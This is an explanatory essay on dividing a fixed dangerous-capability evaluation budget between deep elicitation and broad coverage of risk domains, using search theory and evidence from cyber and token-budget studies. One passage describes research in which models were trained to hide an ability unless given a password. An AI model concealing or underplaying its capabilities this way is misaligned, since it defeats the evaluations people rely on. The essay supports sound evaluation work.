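# Testing a few AI risks deeply or many lightly on a fixed evaluation budget

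## What an evaluation budget buys

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release. Government institutes and independent organisations also run them, usually with access that the company grants. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

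All of these testers have limited staff, computing money and days with the model. They can work hard to find out everything the model can do in one or two risk domains (families of threats that testers treat together), or they can run lighter tests on many. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI (GPAI), specifies four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

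### Why a failed attempt proves little

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, testers choose a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden entry points a model could insert into a company's code in a month. Second, they build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Third, they try to get the model's best possible performance on the proxy. Fourth, they use the score to estimate the real risk. Most of the budget goes into the second and third steps, and anything missed there is also missing from the final estimate.

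A model that exploits a software flaw in a test can exploit that kind of flaw, but when it fails, the cause may lie in the model or in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. In their best example, from cyber security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, on a 2024 benchmark. Another team gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

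The position is somewhat better for deliberate misuse, because testers need to find only what attackers could find. Redwood Research compares the labour and skill of the two groups. It argues that a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches all the lone terrorists it stands in for, so the team's failure is evidence that the terrorists would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept the argument in principle but doubt that current testing finds everything attackers could, especially when the attacker is a state. Any estimate of the most that attackers could do also becomes less reliable over time. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release.

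### Elicitation, method by method

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Elicitation depth is how much of this work goes into one risk domain. There are five main elicitation methods.

Prompting changes the wording of the request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding budget will usually get a better one by telling it to list the guests, venue and food before adding anything up. Testers similarly ask a model to break an attack into stages, or show it a few solved examples first. Prompting is the cheapest method and normally the first one testers try.

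An evaluation budget also buys tools and agent software. Models do better with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the program that connects a model to its tools and runs it in a loop is called a scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing and file reading. The choice of scaffold alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; including them reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. At the harder level, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Testers therefore cannot count on better models to make work on scaffolds unnecessary.

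Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Combined prompting methods did reasonably well where fine-tuning was impossible, but on the most resistant models only fine-tuning and training the model not to refuse succeeded. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often let outside testers only send queries and read the answers, which rules out both kinds of training.

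An evaluation budget also buys repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that manages a task one time in ten will manage it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. An attacker who can tell which attempt worked needs only one success, so the 65% is the relevant figure.

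A token budget caps how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model can read and write, so a larger budget gives the model more room within a single attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a score still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

AISI has tried to make elicitation routine. In 2025 its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising the work across the institute, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out the checklist. Some of it is ordinary experimental practice, such as fixing a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot and keeping test answers out of the training data. Researchers are also expected to report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The rest covers elicitation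 itself, including repairing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying the known prompting techniques before giving up. AISI concedes that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. This affects how to divide a budget, because a week spent eliciting cyber skills may help little with biology.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what a determined user could get from the same model. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test configuration if it leaves out the elicitation used.

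The size of the gap depends on the user. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the domain and the computing they can afford, and AISI uses elicitation experiments to imitate different kinds of attacker. A test that imitates an amateur with a subscription may get far less out of a model than a criminal group with its own programmers could.

Elicitation depth, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability on a task, is easy to confuse with the task's difficulty. Testers often measure difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the independent evaluator METR, found that human time predicts a model's success only imperfectly. If a model fails a very hard task after careless elicitation, the failure is almost no evidence of what the model can or can't do.

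Older guidelines from METR (2024) help testers distinguish poor elicitation from a real lack of ability. With sound elicitation, a model should almost always succeed on the easiest tasks and succeed less often as tasks get harder. If it fails even the easy ones, testers should suspect the elicitation first. METR separates "spurious" failures, such as agent software that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that light training would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Testers should fix the spurious failures or count them as successes. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

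An easy task can also make a clean result (one that shows no dangerous capability) more convincing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses HonestCyberEval, a cyber test that points the model to the code containing the flaw. Real attackers get no such help, so a model's success on this test is only weak evidence of danger, but its failure is quite informative.

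### What is scarce

Mougan and colleagues separate the cost of developing an evaluation from the cost of running it. They also consider its intrusiveness, which is how far the test disturbs the developer's business or requires access to sensitive parts of the model. Coverage is the share of relevant risk domains, and of threats within each, that receives any test. Increasing it mostly raises development costs, since each new domain needs its own tasks. Testing in more depth adds running costs and takes a great deal of skilled labour. The table shows where each scarce resource tends to go. In it, "helpful-only" refers to a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

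| Resource | What depth uses it for | What coverage uses it for | What domains can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff weeks | Tuning prompts and scaffolds, reading failed runs | Building or adapting a test for each domain | Basic agent software, logging and grading code |
| Expert hours | Writing hard tasks, judging answers | A different specialist for each domain | Very little |
| Days of model access | Tuning, repairs and re-runs | Little, if the tests already exist | The whole period, if teams work in parallel |
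| Computing money | Long runs, repeated attempts, fine-tuning | At least one run per domain | A helpful-only model |
| Secure facilities | Work with unguarded models and hazardous results | Little, for light tests of the guarded model | Accounts, access logs, secure rooms |

Evaluations use up staff time quickly. Starace notes that for its study of long software tasks, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less effort on the others. Even a specialist evaluator working in a single domain did not test every model in equal depth.

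Expert hours are the hardest part of the budget to stretch. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less skilled question writers cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because they mostly write easy and medium-difficulty questions, on which the strongest models all score alike. Few virologists can also design a sound test, and their expertise doesn't help with testing cyberattack risks.

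Time is the main limit on outside testers. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing tools and catch obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests, build scaffolds to suit the model or repeat failed runs. A short window therefore pushes testers towards light testing, even if they would prefer to go deeper, unless they have built their tests in advance.

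Computing costs depend heavily on the kind of test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each on nine benchmarks. Eight repetitions, enough to judge reliability, would cost about $320,000. These benchmarks measure general skills, but the long agent tasks in them resemble those in cyber and autonomy testing. For simple question sets, researchers have cut computing a hundredfold or more and still ranked models in nearly the same order. The equivalent saving for agent tasks is two- to three-and-a-half-fold. Wide coverage is cheap, in other words, as long as the tests are questions and answers. (A cheap test that ranks models correctly may still miss a rare dangerous skill.)

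Testing needs secure facilities because the best elicitation requires the most sensitive access. A helpful-only model, or permission to fine-tune, could help a thief or a malicious tester. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and supervised reading rooms, and point out that setting them up takes the developer's staff time. Once in place, most of these precautions can be used for every risk domain. The helpful-only model can too, as Redwood Research observes, but fine-tuning for a dangerous skill has to be redone for each skill.

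In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators. To control costs, *Best Practice* recommends weighing the number of test items and repeated trials against the budget, and trying a small run before paying for a full one. Its main rule for elicitation is to keep three separate sets of tasks: two to five items for exploration, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Testers who tune on the same items they use for the reported score will overstate what the model can do.

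Under this rule, only 20 or 30 of the 100 tasks a specialist writes may count towards the result, with the rest used for tuning. Testing a risk deeply therefore takes many expert hours even when a computer does the tuning. The percentages are a starting point, and a very large set of tasks needs a smaller tuning share. The guidance covers automatically graded tests but not agent tests or studies with human participants, which are among the most expensive kinds. It also describes what evaluators with few resources should put first as an open question.

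### Gaps in coverage and two kinds of error

A programme can leave out whole domains or, less visibly, threats within a domain that it does test. Mougan and colleagues compare three cyber evaluations, in all of which a model must find and exploit flaws in open-source software. None of the three covers other classes of attack, such as breaking encryption. A report that lists "cyber" as tested may rely on only one of these evaluations, and more elicitation on the same tasks would not test for the missing attacks. Coverage can only be measured against the threats people have thought of, and some threats are on nobody's list. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might spot biological dangers that no human tester had thought to look for.

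Testing can mislead in two ways. A test may miss a real ability because the elicitation was thin or the tasks were badly chosen. Readers of the results may also assume that an untested domain is safe.

Missed danger is the expected number of dangerous capabilities that a testing programme fails to find. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a dangerous capability in some domain, and that a test would detect it three times in four. The domain then contributes 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, to missed danger if it is tested, and 0.2 if it is not. False assurance is the part of missed danger that lies in domains readers believe have been cleared. If the evaluators state plainly that they did not test the domain, and readers take note, its 0.2 counts only towards missed danger. If the evaluators don't mention the domain and readers assume it passed, the 0.2 counts towards both.

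Missed danger and false assurance can move in opposite directions. Suppose the evaluators run a weak test in that domain, one that would detect the capability only one time in four, and readers take a clean result at face value. Missed danger falls from 0.2 to 0.15. False assurance, which was zero while everyone knew the domain was untested, rises to 0.15.

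## A simple model of how to divide the budget

The total danger that testers miss is the sum of what they miss in each risk domain, and they want to divide the budget so that this sum is as small as possible. The United States Navy had much the same problem in the Second World War, when it had to search for submarines with a limited number of aircraft and ships. The mathematics from that work applies to dangerous capability evaluations with little change.

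### Search theory

Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces search theory to a wartime navy research group under Philip Morse, where Bernard Koopman and colleagues worked out the basic ideas. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, described the general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks to get the best overall result. Koopman (1957) treated the division of searching effort as an extension of that problem.

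The theory has helped find real wrecks. INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of the mathematician Lawrence Stone, describes the hunt for the nuclear submarine USS Scorpion, lost in May 1968. Richardson mapped the probability that each patch of seabed held the wreck, and Stone spent seven weeks at sea advising on where to look. In October the team found the submarine within 200 yards of the patch with the highest probability. Stone later published the general theory in a 1975 book.

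A search planner needs a probability for each region and a curve showing how the chance of finding the target there grows with effort. In an AI evaluation, risk domains replace regions, and team-weeks (one team working for one week) replace hours at sea. The probabilities for a lost submarine add up to one because it lies in only one place, but those for a model need not, because it may have dangerous capabilities in several domains or in none. The same rule for dividing effort applies, because the expected number of misses is still a sum with one term per domain.

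Koopman used an exponential for the curve. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, explains where it comes from with the example of a person scanning shelves for a book. Each glance has a small chance *g* of landing on the right one, so the chance of not finding it after *n* glances is (1 − *g*)^*n*, which is close to exp(−*ng*). Doubling the number of glances less than doubles the chance of success, because some fall on shelves the person has already scanned. A perfectly orderly search is certain to find the target by the time it has covered the whole area once, while the same effort spent at random succeeds about 63% of the time.

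Elicitation is probably closer to the random search. Testers try a prompt, a tool or a new scaffold, and each has some chance of bringing out the ability. If those chances are small, equal and independent, the chance of missing a real danger falls exponentially with effort, as it does with repeated attempts by the model. Morse gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. Searchers who always direct their next effort where they expect it to help most use up the best opportunities first, and competent testers presumably do the same.

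### The allocation rule

Number the domains *i* = 1, 2, and so on. For each domain, define:

- *p*ᵢ, the chance that the model has a dangerous capability there;
- *s*ᵢ, the severity of missing it, in a unit common to all domains;
- *e*ᵢ, the effort testers spend there, in team-weeks;
- *k*ᵢ, the number of weeks it takes to cut the chance of missing a real danger to about 37% (1/e). A large *k*ᵢ means that the domain is slow to test.

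The expected harm left after testing is

*H* = Σ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ exp(−*e*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ).

Testers choose efforts that add up to the total budget *E* and make *H* as small as possible. If every *s*ᵢ is 1, *H* is the missed danger. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, writes the naval problem in the same form. In that version, the exponent is the area the searcher sweeps divided by the area of the region, so a large region corresponds to a slow domain.

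A little more effort in domain *i* reduces *H* at the rate (*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ) exp(−*e*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ) per week. Suppose two domains both receive effort but one has a higher rate. Moving a day of work to it would then reduce *H*, so the plan was not the best one. In the best plan, every funded domain must have the same rate, which we can call λ. An unfunded domain must have a starting rate, *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ, no higher than λ. Solving for effort gives

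*e*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (*k*ᵢλ)) if *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ is greater than λ, and *e*ᵢ = 0 otherwise,

with λ chosen so that the efforts add up to *E*. In plain terms, the last bit of effort in every funded domain removes the same expected harm, and some domains may get nothing at all.

Morse concedes that leaving regions out is counterintuitive. In one of his examples, a search area is divided into two parts. The small part covers a fifth of the area and has a 40% chance of holding the target, while the large part has a 60% chance. If effort is scarce, all of it should go to the small part, even though the target is probably in the large part, because the same effort would be spread too thinly over the large part to have as good a chance of finding the target.

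If two domains are equally severe and equally likely to be dangerous, a tester should start with the one that is quicker to test but spend most of a large budget on the slower one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of danger, and one is quick to test (*k* = 2), perhaps because automated tasks already exist, while the other is slow (*k* = 8). The first 2.8 weeks of any budget should go to the quick domain. With a budget of 12 weeks, the slow domain should get 7.4 weeks and the quick one 4.6.

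### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. Testers have 12 team-weeks to divide among six equally severe domains, with every *s*ᵢ set to 1. Every *k*ᵢ is 4, so the chance of missing a real danger is 61% after two weeks of testing and 22% after six. The testers can choose a deep plan, with six weeks in each of two domains, or a broad plan, with two weeks in each of the six. The table gives the expected number of missed dangers under each plan. Its last row replaces the exponential curve with one that stays flat for the first four weeks.

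| Assumption | Deep plan | Broad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of danger in every domain | 0.445 | 0.364 |
| 30% in two domains, 5% in the other four | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| 10% in every domain, but no test finds anything before week 4 | 0.474 | 0.600 |

When the risks are equal, the broad plan is the best way to divide the 12 weeks. Without any testing, the expected number of dangers would be 0.6. The deep plan removes nearly all the expected danger in two domains but leaves the other four untested, and those four account for 0.4 of the total. By the sixth week in a domain, more work there reduces the expected number of dangers by only about 0.006 per week, compared with 0.025 in an untested domain. Morse reaches the same conclusion about searches at sea, where planners who know nothing about the target's location should spread their effort evenly.

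When two domains carry most of the risk, as in the second row, the deep plan is again the best possible division, provided the testers have picked the right two. After six weeks of testing, each of those domains has about a 6.7% chance (0.3 × 0.22) of still holding an undetected danger. Another domain is worth a first week of testing only if its own chance of danger is higher than that, and each of the four minor domains has only a 5% chance. They should get some testing once the budget passes about 14 weeks. Severity affects the division in the same way as probability, because only the product *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ matters. A 5% domain should get as much effort as a 30% domain if its severity is six times as high.

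Testers can pick the wrong two domains. If the two 30% risks are both among the four domains that the deep plan leaves out, that plan misses 0.722 dangers, while the broad plan still misses 0.485 because it treats every domain alike. If the testers have either both domains right or both wrong, the deep plan is better only when they are more than about 61% sure that they are right.

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that search planners have the same problem. The plan that is best by a planner's own probabilities can be less likely than another plan to find the target where it really is. When experts disagree, planners usually average their probabilities and make one plan from the average, but Hong finds that averaging the experts' separate plans sometimes gives a better chance of success. These differences fade in a long search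 if the planner gave the true location some probability to begin with, but an outside evaluator with one week of access to a model can't count on them fading.

### When the first weeks find nothing

The results so far assume that the first week is the most productive, which may not be true. Testers might spend a month building a realistic computer network, recruiting specialists and repairing agent software before they could detect anything. In the third row of the table, no test finds a danger before week 4, after which the chance of missing one is exp(−(*e* − 4)/2). The broad plan spends only two weeks on each domain and finds nothing, so all 0.6 expected dangers remain. The deep plan gets two productive weeks in each of its two domains and leaves 0.474. Doubling the budget to 24 weeks would not help an even spread, because four weeks in each of six domains would still find nothing. The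 best plan would then be eight weeks in each of three domains, which would leave 0.341.

The equal-rates rule fails here. The rate of return in the first week is zero in every domain, so comparing rates gives testers no reason to start in any of them. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* notes that funding the steepest return first works when every curve flattens as effort grows, and provides a method for curves that do not. de Guenin (1961) had already warned in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that the exponential was realistic for many military searches but had drawbacks elsewhere. Engler mentions prospecting for minerals and oil as examples. There were exceptions even at sea, such as radar in difficult conditions, where Morse describes returns that nearly level off and then pick up again.

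A slow start favours depth only if each domain needs its own unproductive weeks. Suppose instead that testers spend four weeks on agent software that works for all six domains. Spreading the remaining eight weeks evenly across the domains reduces missed danger to 0.308, while splitting them between two domains leaves it at 0.427, so broad coverage is again better.

### Two ways to read a clean result

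Return to the first row of the table, with a 10% chance of danger everywhere, and suppose that every test comes back clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a tested domain still holds a danger is

*pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*),

where *m* is the chance that the test would miss it. After six weeks of testing this is 2.4%, and after two weeks it is 6.3%. An untested domain stays at 10%, assuming that a clean result in one domain carries no information about another.

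Careful readers will treat only the tested domains as cleared. For them, false assurance is far lower under the deep plan (2 × 2.4%, or 0.048) than under the broad one (6 × 6.3%, or 0.379). The broad plan's figure is slightly above the 0.364 in the table because it leaves out the cases in which a test finds something. Careless readers will treat the whole model as cleared. For them, the deep plan's four untested domains also count, which raises its false assurance to 0.448. The broad plan has no untested domains, so its figure stays somewhat lower, at 0.379.

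If some readers are careless and overlook which domains the testers left out, average false assurance under the deep plan is 0.048 plus 0.4 times the share of such readers. The broad plan gives less false assurance only when that share exceeds about 83%. This threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows how much testers could gain by stating clearly what they did not test.

False assurance is a poor target on its own, because testers with careful readers could reduce it to zero by testing nothing. Under either reading, the expected number of dangers left in the model after clean results is 0.448 with the deep plan and 0.379 with the broad plan. A regulator who wants to know how much danger remains should look at those figures, while one who worries about decisions based on unfounded trust has reason to look at false assurance too. Readers could also stop sorting domains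 into cleared and not cleared, since someone who understood that two weeks of testing had lowered the risk from 10% to 6.3% would not call the domain cleared.

### Testing along a scale of severity

Testers also have to divide effort within a domain, between the dangers they expect to find now and worse ones that may come later. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place all dangers on a single scale of severity, *y*. The AI system's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ, and any test for a danger above that level comes back clean. Test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which testing detects danger around level *y*. The evaluators report the highest level they detect, written *ŷ*. The probability that this is no higher than some level *y* is

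*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* up to *y*ₜ.

The reported level can be *y* or lower only if every test between *y* and the true level misses. This is less likely when those tests are more sensitive. If sensitivity in a band of the scale is proportional to the effort spent there, the chance that every test in that band misses falls exponentially with effort, as in Koopman's model.

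Bova and colleagues work through a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the reported level ends up about two points too low on average. The chance that testers still haven't noticed the system crossing the threshold when it reaches 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If the budget doesn't cover good tests for severe dangers, and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, this chance rises to 41%. A programme with the same weak tests above level 6 but four times the sensitivity below it would miss the crossing only about 9% of the time, because it tests so well between levels 5 and 6.

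The model also covers the reverse case, with weak tests below level 6 and strong ones above. Testers then have little idea how dangerous systems are until well after the systems cross the threshold, and on average they notice the crossing about one point later on the scale than with uniformly good tests. They can catch up quickly once the strong tests apply, but policymakers may have had no time to prepare.

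The paper recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier (the estimated danger level of today's most capable systems) and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the frontier, they can miss a sudden jump in danger, and their errors build up because they use past estimates to decide where to test next. If they test only for a distant threshold, they won't see danger rising toward it. They may take repeated clean results as a reason to cut funding, or find that serious harm was possible below the threshold.

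This advice does not settle how to divide a budget between domains, because the model does not distinguish between them. A cyber danger and a biological danger of the same severity sit at the same point on its scale, so the formula can't be used to compare a week of testing for one with a week of testing for the other. Bova and colleagues leave open how to extend the model to several related measures of danger. They also assume that tests never raise false alarms, and acknowledge that test sensitivity is hard to work out from published evaluations.

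A follow-up paper, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), simulates an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030 to estimate how late a warning comes when the budget is too small. It uses data from METR's study of long software tasks, in which the length of task that AI systems could manage doubled about every seven months. The cost of running a task also roughly doubled with each doubling of the time a human needed for it. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from a 10% to a 90% chance of success for the AI system. When the budget can't cover them all, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. These are also the most expensive, so halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task they can include.

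Bova then compares two ways of scoring the results against a danger threshold, set at tasks that take a person about two weeks. The first extends the way evaluators usually report results, adding up success rates and giving harder tasks more weight. When the budget is much less than full, this score crosses the threshold late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely it is never to cross. The second method, which METR uses, fits a curve relating success to task length and estimates the length at which the system succeeds half the time. Even large budget cuts didn't delay this estimate, because the curve can extend beyond the tasks that the evaluators could afford.

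That suggests careful scoring could replace some of the hardest tests and use less of the budget. However, the simulation may overstate the benefit of careful scoring because it generates successes and failures from the same kind of curve that METR's method fits. Real performance on severe tasks could depart from that trend. Bova also leaves to future work how errors from weak elicitation shrink with research time, which is central to the choice between depth and coverage.

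### Four quantities that decide the answer

Testers would need to know four things before they could use the allocation rule confidently. The easiest to measure is the shape of returns to elicitation, meaning how much each extra week of work adds to a model's score. A team can record this in each domain and check whether the gains start immediately or only after a long preparation.

How prior risk is spread across domains is harder to estimate, because there is no long record of dangerous models from which to count frequencies. INFORMS recounts that Koopman objected to using subjective probabilities in search theory, while Stone found the theory hard to apply without them. Testers have the same difficulty as Stone. Even dividing the budget equally relies on a judgment that the domains are about equally risky and equally quick to test.

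If the risks are very uneven, an even division can waste most of a small budget. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with 50 trials out of a possible 824, a method that adjusted its choices as it went found 86% of the failures an all-knowing tester could have found, weighted by impact, while an even division found 25%. With 700 trials the gap was much smaller, at nearly 100% against about 81%. But these failures were frequent enough to guide the next choice. When weeks of work in a domain turn up nothing, testers have much less to guide them, so they can expect less from a light first round of tests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers a closer case, in which prompts pass a light test but fail when testers repeat them many times.

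Links between domains matter because the worked example treats each domain's risk as separate. If the same general skills lie behind several dangers, a deep test that finds no danger in one domain is also some evidence about the others, so leaving them untested is less risky. The fourth unknown is how people read the results, the only one that testers can change by writing a clearer report.

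## The case for testing a few domains deeply

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, has written that one good evaluation is better than many bad ones, but admits not having worked out which ones are good. Some funders also prefer hard, specific tests. The argument for testing deeply depends on four claims. First, failing to find a dangerous ability means little if testers made only a light attempt to elicit it. Second, attackers can put in more effort than the testers did. Third, more elicitation would reveal abilities that light testing misses. Fourth, most of the expected harm lies in a few domains. If all four are true, the allocation rule gives those domains most of the budget.

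There is good evidence that further elicitation is worthwhile in cyber security, but the evidence in other domains is patchy. The claim about where the harm lies has the least evidence.

### Weak tests that gave wrong scores

The best-known misleading result comes from the cyber test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt et al., April 2024) presented the test and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. The test showed the model a whole program and accepted only a bare answer, so the model had no room to reason and no way to run the program.

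Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave the same model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt. Repeating Meta's original prompt 20 times raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 2% to 20%, but with the tools it reached 100% within ten attempts. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools, scoring 21% over 20 attempts with them and 19% without. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score over 20 attempts from 26% to 72%. Someone who had run only the original prompt could not have known which of these models had a large elicitation gap.

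The model that Meta's test underrated was OpenAI's, though the story is often told as if it were Meta's own. The jump to 100% applies only to buffer overflows. On a harder set of memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76%, or to 55% after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut. They thought models still needed to improve substantially before they could help professional security researchers much. Meta's test therefore badly underestimated the model's ability, but Meta was probably right that such models were not yet dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, draws the same distinction between a conclusion and the reasoning behind it.

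Stein-Perlman's second example is less solid. RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, scored so that 0 matches a starting solution and 1 matches a human expert. On a subset of it, METR got 0.51 from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If elicitation explains the whole difference between the two companies' results for the older model, METR's extra work raised the score ten times as much as switching to the new model did. But in its system card (test report) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic explains that it ran a modified version of four of the tasks on different infrastructure, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation caused Anthropic's lower scores, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published figures.

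In a third case, the score rose without any new elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

Some advocates of depth want testers to do more than give models tools and repeated attempts. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies should fine-tune a model for a specific dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, and test that version. He found that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and saw limited evidence that it had followed through. In a reply to Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team helped to start dangerous capability testing in 2022, recalled warning at the time that the testing would be "worse than useless if they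 don't eventually make fine-tuning an important part". Colleagues agreed that they would get there eventually, but almost three years later fine-tuning was still not the norm.

Kokotajlo's phrase can be literally true, since a weak test that readers trust adds to false assurance.

### What larger token budgets revealed

The best evidence that more testing effort reveals more capability comes from experiments with token budgets, the easiest part of elicitation to vary. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published a joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in which the model acts and sees the result. Both condensed the record of earlier work so that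 a model could continue after reaching the limit on how much text it can hold at once.

Recent models performed better with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The runs were still inexpensive. AISI's cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

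AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A tester who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no success at the smaller budget and a 17% chance at the larger one.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each extra point required more tokens than the last. AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely and that it could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, but the overall pattern was clear.

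A logarithmic curve like this one favours depth more than the simple model's exponential curve does, at least for testers with large budgets. If the chance of finding a danger also grew with the logarithm of effort, a domain that carried six times the risk of another but was just as quick to test should get six times the effort, however large the budget. Under the exponential curve, the best division becomes more even as the budget grows. This comparison is suggestive at best, because success on test tasks is only a rough guide to the chance of finding a danger.

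AISI then ran a wider study covering software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare as well as cyber security. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A government that relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both what models could do and how quickly they were improving.

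This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through *The Last Ones*, a simulated network that AISI uses to test cyber attacks, and no model broke through with fewer than 30 million tokens.

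Extra tokens helped more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public tests, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The table compares scores at the token budgets that published evaluations usually allow with scores at the study's larger budgets.

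| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
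| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

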